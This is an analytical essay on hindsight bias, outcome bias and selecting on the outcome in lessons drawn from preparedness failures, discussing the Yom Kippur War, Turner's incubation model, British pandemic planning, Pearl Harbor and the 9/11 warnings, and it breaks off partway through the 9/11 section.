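# Hindsight bias and case selection in lessons drawn from preparedness failures

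## How a disaster becomes a lesson about an unexamined assumption

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was because one knows that it happened. It matters for disaster preparedness because governments, armies and companies learn much of what they know about preparedness from postmortems, whose investigators already know the outcome. The investigators also study an unusual sample of plans, mostly ones that failed. Many postmortems conclude that the planners relied on an assumption nobody had examined. People have long disputed whether anyone could have picked out that assumption beforehand from among all the others in the plan.

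The Yom Kippur War is a much-studied example. At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel simultaneously. According to *Enigma*, the Brookings Institution's history of the intelligence failure, 1,400 Syrian tanks faced 177 Israeli ones on the Golan Heights, and five Egyptian divisions faced some 450 Israeli soldiers in sixteen small forts along the Suez Canal. Israel recovered and came out ahead militarily, but more than 2,500 Israelis died. The army had counted on advance notice because at least three-quarters of its strength lay in reservists, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, needed 24 hours to call them all up. Notice came at 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack, and it gave the wrong hour.

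The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry led by Israel's chief justice, Shimon Agranat, traced the late warning mainly to a belief known in Israel as "the conception". This held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Military Intelligence was then Israel's only body for assessing intelligence, and its officers judged that Egypt was still too weak in the air. They therefore took the troops massing at the canal for an exercise, and on the eve of the war they still rated an attack as improbable. The commission charged them with "obdurate adherence" to a belief that had become obsolete, and called for the removal of the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, and Elazar.

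The belief was better founded than that verdict suggests. Much of it came from Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of the late Egyptian president Nasser, who had volunteered to spy for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Marwan reported that Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) accepts this as a true account of Egyptian thinking at the time. Some time after April 1973, Marwan reported that Sadat had changed his mind and now thought Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would protect an army that went only about five miles beyond the canal. But Israeli intelligence held on to the belief that had once been correct.

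### From the event to the rule

A war leads to a lesson through five steps: the disaster, the inquiry, a chain of causes, a named assumption and a general rule. At each step, either somebody's choice or circumstances determine the result.

Whether there is an inquiry at all depends on whether there is a disaster. Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* recounts that the prime minister, Golda Meir, wanted an orderly investigation at some proper time, and that only public pressure brought about a commission on 21 November 1973. Less than a year earlier, her office had received reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December 1972. Ministers discussed the reports, but Sadat drew back, and nobody set up a commission to ask why there had been no war.

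The inquiry's terms of reference then limit which causes it can find. The cabinet asked the commission about the information available before the war, how officials had assessed it, and the army's readiness and conduct until it had contained the attack. The brief left out diplomacy, which Oren regards as a gaping omission because, in his account, Meir badly underrated the risk of refusing to bargain over Sinai. He is a hostile critic of the commission, but the wording of the cabinet's resolution supports him on this point.

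Investigators trace the causes backwards from the harm. The lines were thin because the reserves had not arrived; the reserves were late because the warning was late; the warning was late because analysts had explained away the enemy's build-up; and they had explained it away because of the conception. Each link in this chain is sound. But because investigators know that war followed, they look at each step for whatever led towards it, and have little reason to list the evidence from the same day that gave grounds for expecting peace.

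Several beliefs along that chain could have served as the named assumption. Besides the conception, the commission faulted Military Intelligence's promise that it would always give enough warning. Commanders had also planned to pour fuel into the canal and set it alight, but the plan failed, and no famous lesson has come from it. Half of the conception was even right, since Syria did attack together with Egypt. Oren argues that the commission blamed the wrong belief, and that the damaging one was that Israel's small standing army could hold both fronts. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, an article from an Israeli security institute, gives him some support, saying that Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, both misjudged the risk that the regular forces would struggle until the reserves came. People who know the outcome and have had decades to study the documents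 still disagree about which assumption did the damage, which is a reason to doubt that planners could find it in advance.

The last step is to turn the lesson into a general rule, because the error about Egyptian bombers is unlikely to recur in that form and others can use the lesson only once it is abstract. The Center for Israel Education's summary, *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), reports the commission's complaint that officers had not properly re-examined their beliefs, and describes a new unit within Military Intelligence whose main task was to argue against accepted premises. A generation of intelligence officers has since read the commission's findings as a cautionary tale, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, and a later head of the service wrote of the need for a "constant presence of doubt". By this stage the lesson is to examine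 your assumptions, which applies to any plan but no longer helps a planner decide which assumption to examine.

The reforms did not prevent a relapse either. The commission had also recommended that other agencies build up their own analysts as rivals to Military Intelligence. Brookings describes how this arrangement failed in Lebanon in 1982, when the head of Military Intelligence would not challenge the Mossad's faith in its Lebanese allies. One relapse is weak evidence against the rule, though, because a bad plan that a dissenting analyst stopped would be much less visible afterward.

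### Four things that "unexamined" can mean

Strictly, an unexamined assumption is a belief that a plan depends on and that nobody tested, according to a later inquiry. In practice, people use the term for four situations, and there is an example of each from 1973.

- Never stated: nobody had worked out in detail how the regular army would stop a surprise attack on both fronts alone, so the belief that it could do so stayed mostly implicit.
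- Stated but untested: Military Intelligence promised in writing in 1972 that it could give five or six days' warning, and the commission found no grounds for such an assurance.
- Tested and accepted: Marwan warned in April 1973 of war in mid-May, Zeira relied on the conception and called it very unlikely, and May passed quietly.
- Doubted but overruled: Zusia Keniezer, head of the Jordan desk in Military Intelligence, concluded in late September that war was near, and Shalev dismissed him as an "alarmist".

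Keniezer was not alone. On 1 October and again on 3 October, a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior documents that conflicted with the accepted view, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes an officer who was reprimanded for forecasting a Syrian attack.

Of these beliefs, only the one about the regular army and the promise of warning fit the strict definition. The conception does not, because ministers had heard it, argued about it and then watched it apparently pass a test. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a cabinet meeting at which Zeira, who two days earlier had put the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero", told ministers that it would be illogical for Egypt to open fire. Several ministers spoke against relying so much on logic. Meir's view was "It isn't logical,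 it shouldn't happen, but it might."

The test was weaker than it looked because much of Egypt's artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal after its exercise ended in May. There is also a dispute about what Israeli officials thought that spring. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* argues from official protocols that Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters reached Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war, and that Israeli leaders noticed and updated their plans. On this account, the army called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. If that is right, officials saw in April that the basis for their confidence was gone but were confident again by October, which is harder to explain than a failure to check the assumption.

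The four situations need different remedies. A written list of assumptions would expose an unstated belief, but it would not have helped Keniezer, whose superiors knew his view and rejected it. He lacked a way past Shalev to the people who made decisions. A demand for evidence might have exposed the weakness in the promise of early warning. The conception, however, had evidence behind it, and only someone who checked whether Sadat still thought as he had in 1970 or 1971 would have found the flaw.

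### Three questions inside "they should have known"

The charge that officials should have known also combines several questions. One is whether the information was available, and in 1973 most of it was. King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly on 25 September and told Meir that the Syrian army was already in position to attack. Aerial photographs in early October showed 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan, up from 250 six months before. On 5 October Soviet aircraft began flying the families of diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The date of the attack was harder to learn because the Egyptian and Syrian commands confirmed it only about three days ahead. Israeli interrogators later surveyed 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers and found one who had known it on 3 October.

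Whether the information stood out from the rest is harder to settle. Egypt was holding an exercise that its newspapers had announced. Syria had lost thirteen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September, so fear of an Israeli attack could explain its build-up. Military Intelligence had also been right in the spring, when others sounded the alarm. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, suspects that analysts could not have foreseen the war from what they had, partly because of second-hand reports that young officers still fail to predict it in a training exercise. The commission disagreed. Its members thought that a deployment of that size, facing the fronts in that way, had no precedent, and that officers should not have mistaken it for a drill.

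The remaining question is whether the benefits of acting on the information outweighed the harms at the time. At the meeting with Meir on the morning the war began, Dayan resisted a full call-up because others would see it as Israel starting a war. Elazar agreed that it would incriminate Israel but still wanted to call up 200,000 reservists. Meir ordered a large mobilisation but refused a first strike from the air because she feared the diplomatic damage. A call-up some days earlier might only have led Sadat to postpone the attack. Oren thinks he would have mocked the Israelis as panic-prone and waited for another opportunity.

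Cheaper measures were available, and some people took them without giving up the conception. Dayan thought Hussein was exaggerating, yet he sent part of an armoured brigade to the Golan the day after the king's visit, and Brookings credits those reinforcements with saving that front. The commission applied similar reasoning to Elazar, writing that on the data he had, he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday, even with the enemy's intentions still unclear. This is the most defensible part of their verdict, because someone who still believed the conception could have agreed that a small chance of a two-front war justified some expense.

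### Judging with the ending known

Hindsight bias distorts the answer to the second question, whether the signs stood out. Someone who knows that the war came finds it hard to see the exercise at the canal as anything but a disguise. Repetition probably makes this worse, and Israelis have been retelling this case for fifty years. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* warns that the more often people who lead reviews of training simulations see a case, the harder they find it to recall their first encounter with it.

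Outcome bias, a separate error from hindsight bias, is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider could know. On 3 October Meir shook Shalev's hand and thanked him for calming her down; six months later the commission wanted him out of intelligence work. In May, his service had earned credit for an estimate that rested on the same belief. Part of the difference in treatment is fair, since the evidence of an attack was much stronger by October, but nobody has a clean way to separate that part from the effect of the outcome. Someone can avoid hindsight bias and still commit outcome bias by granting that the war looked unlikely but condemning the officers because it happened.

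Selecting on the outcome is the error of studying only cases that ended one way, such as disasters. A historian who studies only surprise attacks may find a stubborn belief behind every one and still not know the base rate of such beliefs, which is how common they are across all years, including those without an attack. Estimating that rate would also require studying false alarms, such as the warning of December 1972, which no attack followed.

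A scenario audit is any set procedure for listing and testing the assumptions behind a plan before anyone relies on it. The name comes from the planning scenario, the course of events that a plan is built to meet. For Israel in 1973, that scenario was an attack with days of notice. Whether an audit could have helped depends on whether the faulty assumption was identifiable beforehand, meaning that someone with the information of the time could have singled it out from the many other assumptions open to doubt.

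On one view, a faulty assumption can usually be identified before the disaster, because the contrary evidence is already on file and somebody inside the organization has already objected. On an opposing view, the decisive warnings stand out only afterwards, when everyone knows which of the many in circulation came true. Critics of postmortems doubt that a collection of failures can show which beliefs lead to failure, since planners who succeeded may have held the same beliefs. In *Why postmortems fail*, Jervis (2022), one of these critics, blames political pressure and psychological bias for the flawed methods of most such studies.

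## The case that the assumption could have been found in time

The view that planners can find a faulty assumption before it does harm owes most to the British sociologist Barry Turner. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he analysed 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years, looking for what organisations had known and believed long before the accidents. Turner thought that one person's error could rarely cause a disaster in a place people believed to be safe, unless other errors had been building up there for years. People tended instead to blame accidents on a broken part or a careless worker.

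Turner called the years before a disaster the incubation period. At the start, people share beliefs about the dangers they face and take precautions to match. During incubation, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people overlook or misread them. Then a precipitating event exposes the gap in the precautions, and the harm follows at once. Rescue comes next, and then people revise their beliefs. If Turner is right, someone looking for a bad assumption may have years to find it.

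He sorted the events that people miss during incubation into four groups:

- False assumptions: people hold rigid beliefs, ignore complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy", a problem that hides a bigger one.
- Trouble with information: the situation is complex, the useful facts lie among useless ones, and strangers such as visitors or trespassers add to the danger.
- Lapsed precautions: staff break rules that are out of date or that they have never heard of, and nobody notices.
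- Reluctance to fear the worst: people play down a danger as it grows.

*Barry Turner*, a retrospective article on Turner's work, includes passages in which he warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight and accepted that there are limits to anyone's power to prevent disaster. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) describes officials before a disaster as facing an ill-structured problem, which the inquiry's recommendations later turn into a well-structured one. People who learn about the problem afterwards see it in its well-structured form, so the warnings look clearer to them than they did to the officials. Turner also selected on the outcome, since all the reports he studied concerned disasters.

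### Warnings that reached somebody's desk

Disasters that repeat earlier ones help avoid some of these difficulties. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, complained that people had often known the cause of a man-made disaster beforehand and done little or nothing to prevent it from happening or recurring. Suppose an inquiry into a fire recommends a precaution, and a similar fire later breaks out in a building whose owners never adopted it. The inquiry made its recommendation with hindsight about the first fire but without knowing that the second would happen. The recommendation might still have been a poor one. Toft and Reynolds (2005), in *Generation of hindsight*, report that some former witnesses found public inquiries too adversarial, too narrow in what they considered and too keen to blame someone.

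Chun Wei Choo, who studies how organisations use information, takes a firmer line than Turner. In *Organizational disasters*, Choo (2008) argues that people can foresee such disasters. He thinks warnings usually exist but organisations block them. Sometimes people miss a warning because it does not fit what they believe. Sometimes they recognise it but discount it, or they take it seriously but the organisation's rules and divisions keep them from acting.

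Two of his cases strongly support the position. In mid-1994 internal auditors at Barings, a London merchant bank, reported that Nick Leeson was running both the trading side and the back office of its futures business in Singapore, and recommended separating the two roles. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group finance director both saw the report. Nobody had acted on it by February 1995, when Leeson's unauthorised trading, which had lost about $1 billion, bankrupted Barings.

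The other case concerns Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a rival drug, naproxen. Merck explained the difference by assuming that naproxen protected the heart. Researchers could test this assumption by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Merck eventually made that comparison in a trial meant to find out whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps, and patients on Vioxx had twice the risk of heart attack or stroke of those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

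Choo's account of the attacks of September 2001 is weaker. An FBI agent in Phoenix wrote in July 2001 that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. But American officials generally expected an attack abroad, and they were worried enough that FBI agents investigating an earlier bombing in Yemen had to leave the country. The Phoenix memo described one possibility among several, whereas the Barings auditors had identified an existing fault.

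Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins's *Predictable Surprises* (2004) gave this position its best-known label. They call a disaster a predictable surprise when leaders knew that a problem existed and would not solve itself, the problem was getting worse, and fixing it meant accepting a definite cost now to avoid a larger but uncertain one later. These criteria do not require the problem to stand out from others. An organisation might know of forty problems that meet all of them and have the money to fix five.

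### Britain's plan for influenza

The British government's pandemic preparations are a good test because a public inquiry has since published much of the record. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry can compel people to hand over documents, and for this report it obtained more than 200 witness statements and heard 68 witnesses.

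British officials planned for emergencies using a national risk assessment, in which each group of risks had a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Infectious disease had two. In the 2019 edition, the scenario for an influenza pandemic had 32.8 million people falling ill and 820,000 dying. The scenario for an outbreak of some other new disease had 2,000 people falling ill and 200 dying. Officials had modelled the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The influenza scenario had more than 4,000 times as many deaths, and no scenario fell between them. Planners were therefore assuming that only influenza could cause a pandemic, or at least that a plan for influenza would work for any other disease.

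In its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, the government also assumed that Britain would almost certainly be unable to contain a new virus and that local measures would do little to slow it. It planned for half the population to fall ill and for up to 2.5% of those people to die, and aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers largely abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

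Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that planning to cope with the deaths instead of preventing them was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. As with Israel in 1973, people who know the outcome disagree about which assumption did the most harm. Hancock had an interest in the answer because he had been in charge of the strategy for eighteen months before he abandoned it. But Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed with him about prevention, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. Whitty believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he also saw sense in having a plan for when all else fails.

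People stated the influenza assumption but never tested it. The strategy stated that its plans could be adapted to an outbreak such as SARS, an idea people summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Sally Davies, who was chief medical officer when the government published the strategy, could not recall any debate about including other kinds of pandemic.

### Doubts on file before 2020

Several officials, advisers and government-commissioned reviewers had nevertheless recorded doubts about the planning. The table lists the main doubts and shows whether each concerned the influenza assumption.

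| Date | Who | What they recorded | Did it concern the influenza assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Deirdre Hine, reviewing the response to swine flu | Planners might mistake the worst-case scenario for a prediction | Partly: she doubted the use of a single scenario |
| February 2013 | Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens | An outbreak like SARS was probable, but nobody could yet estimate more than that | Yes, as a caveat |
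| October 2013 | Mark Walport, chief scientific adviser, to the prime minister | Officials made uneven use of the risk assessment for prevention | No: he meant all kinds of risk |
| February 2016 | Participants in Exercise Alice | Britain needed a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation | Yes: the imagined disease was a coronavirus |
| October 2016 | Participants in Exercise Cygnus | Britain's plans could not meet the demands of a severe pandemic | No: the imagined disease was influenza |
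| July 2019 | Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, to the Cabinet Office | The risk assessment did not capture how one risk can worsen another | No |

The two exercises show how much a rehearsal depends on its starting scenario. Exercise Cygnus was a large, three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The people who ran it found serious weaknesses, but because they had assumed influenza, they had no occasion to ask what would happen with a different virus. Exercise Alice was a smaller event about MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of people known to have caught it. Its participants asked for work on quarantine, community sampling and tracking patients' contacts, all of which mattered in 2020. Hallett found that governments had not learned enough from past exercises.

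After his letter, Walport raised prevention with officials again in June and October 2014, and he later told the inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". Civil servants did discuss the point. In March 2017 the board overseeing the next risk assessment thought it admirable to support decisions about prevention, but did not want this to make the document less agile. As with Keniezer's warning in 1973, people heard the doubt and set it aside.

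The best argument for the position is that these doubts were written down and dated, and some pointed to something cheap to check. Because a doubt is dated, nobody can have revised it after learning the outcome. If it is also specific, people cannot later stretch it to cover whatever happened. Where checking is cheap, officials cannot easily claim that they lacked the money to do it.

In risk assessments from 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly wrote that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for this plan but did not receive it. She received only interim plans from two public health agencies, a 2003 plan for SARS and a 2014 plan for MERS that was for internal use only. She is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. Anybody in the Cabinet Office could have asked to see it at any time in those eleven years, with almost no effort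 and without knowing that a coronavirus pandemic was coming.

Even a planner who felt sure that the next pandemic would be influenza also had good reason to question the strategy. In 2018 officials told Hancock that the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year was about 3%, based on the three in the twentieth century. According to the figures in Hallett's report, those three killed about 270,000 people in Britain, an average of about 2,700 a year over the century. That was reason enough to ask whether Britain could prevent some of the deaths in the next one. Research into that question would have been affordable. Between 2009 and January 2020 the health department's research institute committed about £3.8 million to studies that scientists could prepare in advance and start when an outbreak began.

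Checking the assumption would have cost much less than acting on the result. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the risk assessments, told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than her unit had. A national testing and tracing system is also expensive to keep ready. The case for checking is therefore stronger than the case that ministers should have paid for every measure the check might have shown to be useful.

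### Hindsight on one side, optimism on the other

Hallett rejected the claim, made to the inquiry by several witnesses and government departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. She thought SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale foreseeable, and called its absence from the risk assessments a fundamental error. But she accepted that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to plan for it and for a smaller outbreak like SARS. She also accepted that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

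Her inference from SARS and MERS is open to challenge because both were near misses, which can support opposite conclusions. SARS reached about 8,100 recorded cases and MERS about 2,500, so a planner in 2019 could have concluded that coronaviruses were dangerous but containable. Unlike Covid-19, SARS did not spread widely through people without symptoms. Planners could have asked what would happen if the next coronavirus did, but SARS itself gave them little reason to expect it.

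In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) raises a more general objection. He uses the 1988 fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines aircraft to dispute the idea that every technological failure implies an error that somebody could in principle have foreseen. Even if he is right about aircraft, the missing SARS plan is different, because finding out whether a document exists requires no new knowledge.

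Supporters of the position can answer the charge of hindsight by pointing to optimism bias, the tendency to think bad outcomes are less likely than they are, especially for oneself or one's own plans. The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, guidance for investigating accidents at chemical plants, advises investigators to weigh hindsight bias against optimism bias. An assessment made before an accident may assume that safety equipment will work, staff will follow emergency procedures and everyone in danger will be warned. Plants also come to differ from their original designs as people build, maintain and alter them. An investigator who thinks the accident was likelier than the original assessment implied may therefore be correcting a mistake. A sceptic who discounts the inquiry's judgement for hindsight should also discount the planners' judgement for optimism,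 though nobody has given a general figure for either discount.

British planners were optimistic about their own readiness, as the claims about the SARS plan and "ready for anything" suggest, but not about the disease, which they expected to kill up to 820,000 people. The Welsh government's risk scores also implied that it was getting better at limiting a pandemic's effects, and its senior official later conceded that the scores should have been higher. A fair correction for optimism would therefore discount official statements about readiness more than official estimates of harm.

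The National Academies also suggest that investigators decide how far to suspect hindsight by looking at safety assessments from similar facilities. Investigators should be wary of blaming the facility that had the accident if those assessments missed the same chain of events, but hindsight is less of a worry if the assessments included it.

For Britain the result of this comparison is mixed. Experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health emergency. George Osborne, a former chancellor, knew of no Western treasury that had planned for a whole population staying at home for months, and an international index in 2019 rated Britain among the best-prepared countries. By that standard the planners made an ordinary mistake. But the countries that SARS had hit took a different approach, and Hancock told the inquiry he had "no idea" why the British strategy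 had not considered it. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS. The assumption probably looked more doubtful to planners who had already fought a coronavirus, and the British could easily have learned from them. The government never updated the 2011 strategy, so it included no lessons from MERS either.

Officials have since changed their approach. The 2022 risk assessment has more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, after the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for each risk in 2021. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that Hallett published an update in January 2025 after receiving the governments' responses to her report. These changes show that officials now accept the criticism, but officials made them after seeing the outcome, so they are poor evidence that the fault was noticeable earlier.

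### What the position still has to show

Turner's supporters can show that doubts about a plan were recorded before the disaster, but they also have to show that those doubts made the assumption identifiable beforehand. In the British case, the World Health Organization's list of diseases in urgent need of research gives them some support. It included both SARS and MERS in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a stand-in for an unknown infection. A coronavirus was therefore on a short list of candidates. However, the list left out well-known diseases with vaccines, such as influenza, so it was not evidence that planners had ranked influenza too high.

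Other facts count against them. Scientists estimate that about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people. Of the six doubts in the table, only the committee's caveat and the requests from Exercise Alice directly concerned a new disease other than influenza, and neither included a warning that the next pandemic might well be a coronavirus. Walport's letter listed several ways to improve the whole risk assessment. The 2009 pandemic was mild, with 457 deaths officially recorded in Britain, and Hine's leading recommendation afterwards was that ministers should decide how to keep their response in proportion to the risk. An official who took that advice seriously might have worried about overreacting.

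The inquiry's archive cannot settle whether the assumption could have been found in time. Its staff already knew which emergency had happened when they judged more than 18,000 documents relevant. They had no reason to include letters from the same years about floods, power cuts or terrorism, some of which may have been as pointed as Walport's. Anyone arguing that the assumption could have been found would need to collect the objections that officials and advisers raised against every part of a risk assessment in a single year, such as 2013, and find some feature, visible at the time, that distinguished the doubts about pandemic planning from the rest.

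## The case that warnings stand out only afterwards

The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter came close to making that kind of comparison for a single disaster. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she asked why Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 surprised a government that was intercepting Japanese messages. She studied both the evidence that pointed to Hawaii and the evidence that pointed elsewhere.

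### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter called evidence of a particular danger a signal, and the useless or misleading evidence around it noise. According to a review of her book that the CIA has released, she concluded that the Americans had the relevant material but lost it among too much irrelevant material. Officials in Washington had to pick out signals about Pearl Harbor from a vast number about the war in Europe. People also tend to notice signals that fit what they already expect, and in late 1941 American officials expected Japan to strike in South-East Asia. They were partly right, since Japan invaded Malaya on the same day it attacked Pearl Harbor.

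Wohlstetter's best-known point is that a signal becomes clear only after the event. Beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", because it fits several possible futures. When Japanese diplomats burned their codes, for example, they might have been preparing for war almost anywhere. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the burning seemed to have only one meaning. If she is right, much of the clarity that investigators find in an old file comes from knowing the outcome, and they cannot remove that clarity by reading the file more carefully.

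Copple (2024) describes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* how Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer, saw no warning in the Japanese carriers' radio silence. Carriers at sea usually produced a different pattern of messages, so he assumed that these were still in home waters. The Japanese were also deliberately adding noise by changing their call signs and sending false messages from stations on land. Egypt similarly announced in 1973, two days before attacking Israel, that it had released 20,000 reservists.

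Copple nevertheless thinks the Americans had ample warning. In December 1940 Claude Bloch, the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii, told navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor, but he gave no date. On 27 November 1941 the navy warned of a "sudden aggressive move in any direction" and gave a rough date, but did not name a place. About an hour before the attack, two radar operators reported aircraft approaching the island. The lieutenant on duty told them to disregard the aircraft because he thought they were American bombers arriving from the mainland, and he did not radio the planes to check.

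Wohlstetter's argument explains why officials in Washington did not single out Hawaii in November. It does less to excuse the lieutenant, because a radio call would have tested his explanation. In *Pearl Harbor*, another article released by the CIA, Northridge puts more blame on national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If he is right, better judgement might have helped even with the same amount of noise. Wohlstetter herself did not think the problem was hopeless. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), she compared the attack with the Cuban missile crisis to learn how governments might foresee such crises or at least make them less severe.

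### Estimates that leaders heard and dismissed

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less often from analysts who miss the relevant data. Unlike Choo, who thinks people can foresee disasters, Betts concluded that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms weaken over time.

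Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year people brought him predictions of war, and he denied them. He was wrong only twice, so his record was about 96% accurate but useless in the two years that mattered. Chan argues in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that accuracy alone is the wrong standard for warnings, because their value depends on the policy they serve.

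Betts argues that most of the proposed remedies are impractical or create new problems. Worst-case analysis means planning for the most harmful thing an enemy could do. A government that always did this would pay for many needless alarms, might frighten its enemy into attacking, and would eventually stop taking its own worst cases seriously. A devil's advocate has to argue against the prevailing view whatever it is, so colleagues learn to discount his objections, including the correct ones. The unit that Israel created after 1973 to challenge accepted premises runs this risk.

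Another remedy is multiple advocacy, in which several officials argue different positions before a leader. Betts points out that if the advocates are equally matched, the arrangement strengthens bad arguments as well as good ones, and a leader who is not an expert will struggle to choose between experts. Leaders also have little time. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts could not read every analysis relevant to his work.

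Two failures can also teach opposite lessons. During the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Betts blames the surprise of October 1973 largely on officials disregarding warning signs that contradicted the finished analysis. Some reforms proposed in Israel after that war would have copied bodies the Americans already had, but American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

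Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's claims that accurate signals are always present in the intelligence system before a major failure and that failures are nevertheless inevitable. Wirtz examines how scholars have tried to reconcile the two claims, but the claims conflict less than they seem to. An agency that receives enough warnings will have one that matches almost any disaster, so finding an accurate warning in the files does little to show that anyone could have picked it out. Betts also claims that leaders often hear correct estimates, which researchers can test separately in archives.

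### The warnings of 2001

The bipartisan commission on al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 published its report in 2004. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the commissioners that warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists numbered in the tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands". His figure was an estimate, and the commissioners did not tie it to a single year.

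The numbers are firmer for the few warnings that reached the president. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, more than 40 articles in the President's Daily Brief between 20 January and 10 September 2001 concerned Osama bin Laden. Each brief contained six to eight articles. If the president received a brief on most days, he saw about 1,200 to 1,900 articles in that period, and 2% to 3% of them were about bin Laden. The article of 6 August, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", was the thirty-sixth of these and the first about an attack inside the country.

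The commissioners found that the summer's threats included few details of time, place, method or target. The table shows some of the more specific warnings.

| When in 2001 | Warning | Time | Place | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Clarke to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice | None | Pennsylvania Avenue, outside the White House | Truck bomb |
| Early May | A person who walked into an FBI office | None | London, Boston and New York | None |
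| Mid-May | An anonymous caller to an American embassy | None | United States | High explosives |
| Late May | Reports of a plot to free prisoners | None | Abroad | Taking hostages, perhaps by hijacking |
| 22 June | The CIA to its station chiefs | Next few days | None | Suicide attack |
| Late June | Reports of a "severe blow" | Next two weeks | None | None |
| Late August | A foreign intelligence service | None | United States | None |

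None of these warnings combined a time, a place and a method. The May tip about London, Boston and New York illustrates Wohlstetter's point. It stands out in hindsight because two of the hijacked planes took off from Boston and hit New York, but it also named London and did not mention aircraft. The commissioners could not say for certain whether any of the summer's reports related to the attacks.

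Officials acted on the warnings, mostly abroad, because most of the specific threats were there. They closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, and worked with some 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells. The commissioners thought these operations might have averted attacks on two or three embassies. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that a warning's success lies on a spectrum from complete failure to complete success. On that view, the warnings of summer 2001 partly succeeded overseas and failed at home, where nobody told the domestic agencies what to do.

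### What the Commission claimed and why Posner dissented

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, quotes Wohlstetter on its first page. The commissioners asked themselves whether insights that seemed apparent in 2004 "would really have been meaningful at the time". They nevertheless concluded that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

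Several people had imagined the method. In August 1998 intelligence agencies received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but could not corroborate it. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was responsible for airline security, included a suicide hijacking among a few main scenarios. They judged it unlikely because hijackers who died could not negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic. Clarke thought a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one of many speculative theories.

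The commissioners' reply to Clarke is the best argument against the view that the noise was overwhelming. Since Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks, most of which had the same steps:

- Work out how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
- Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
- Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
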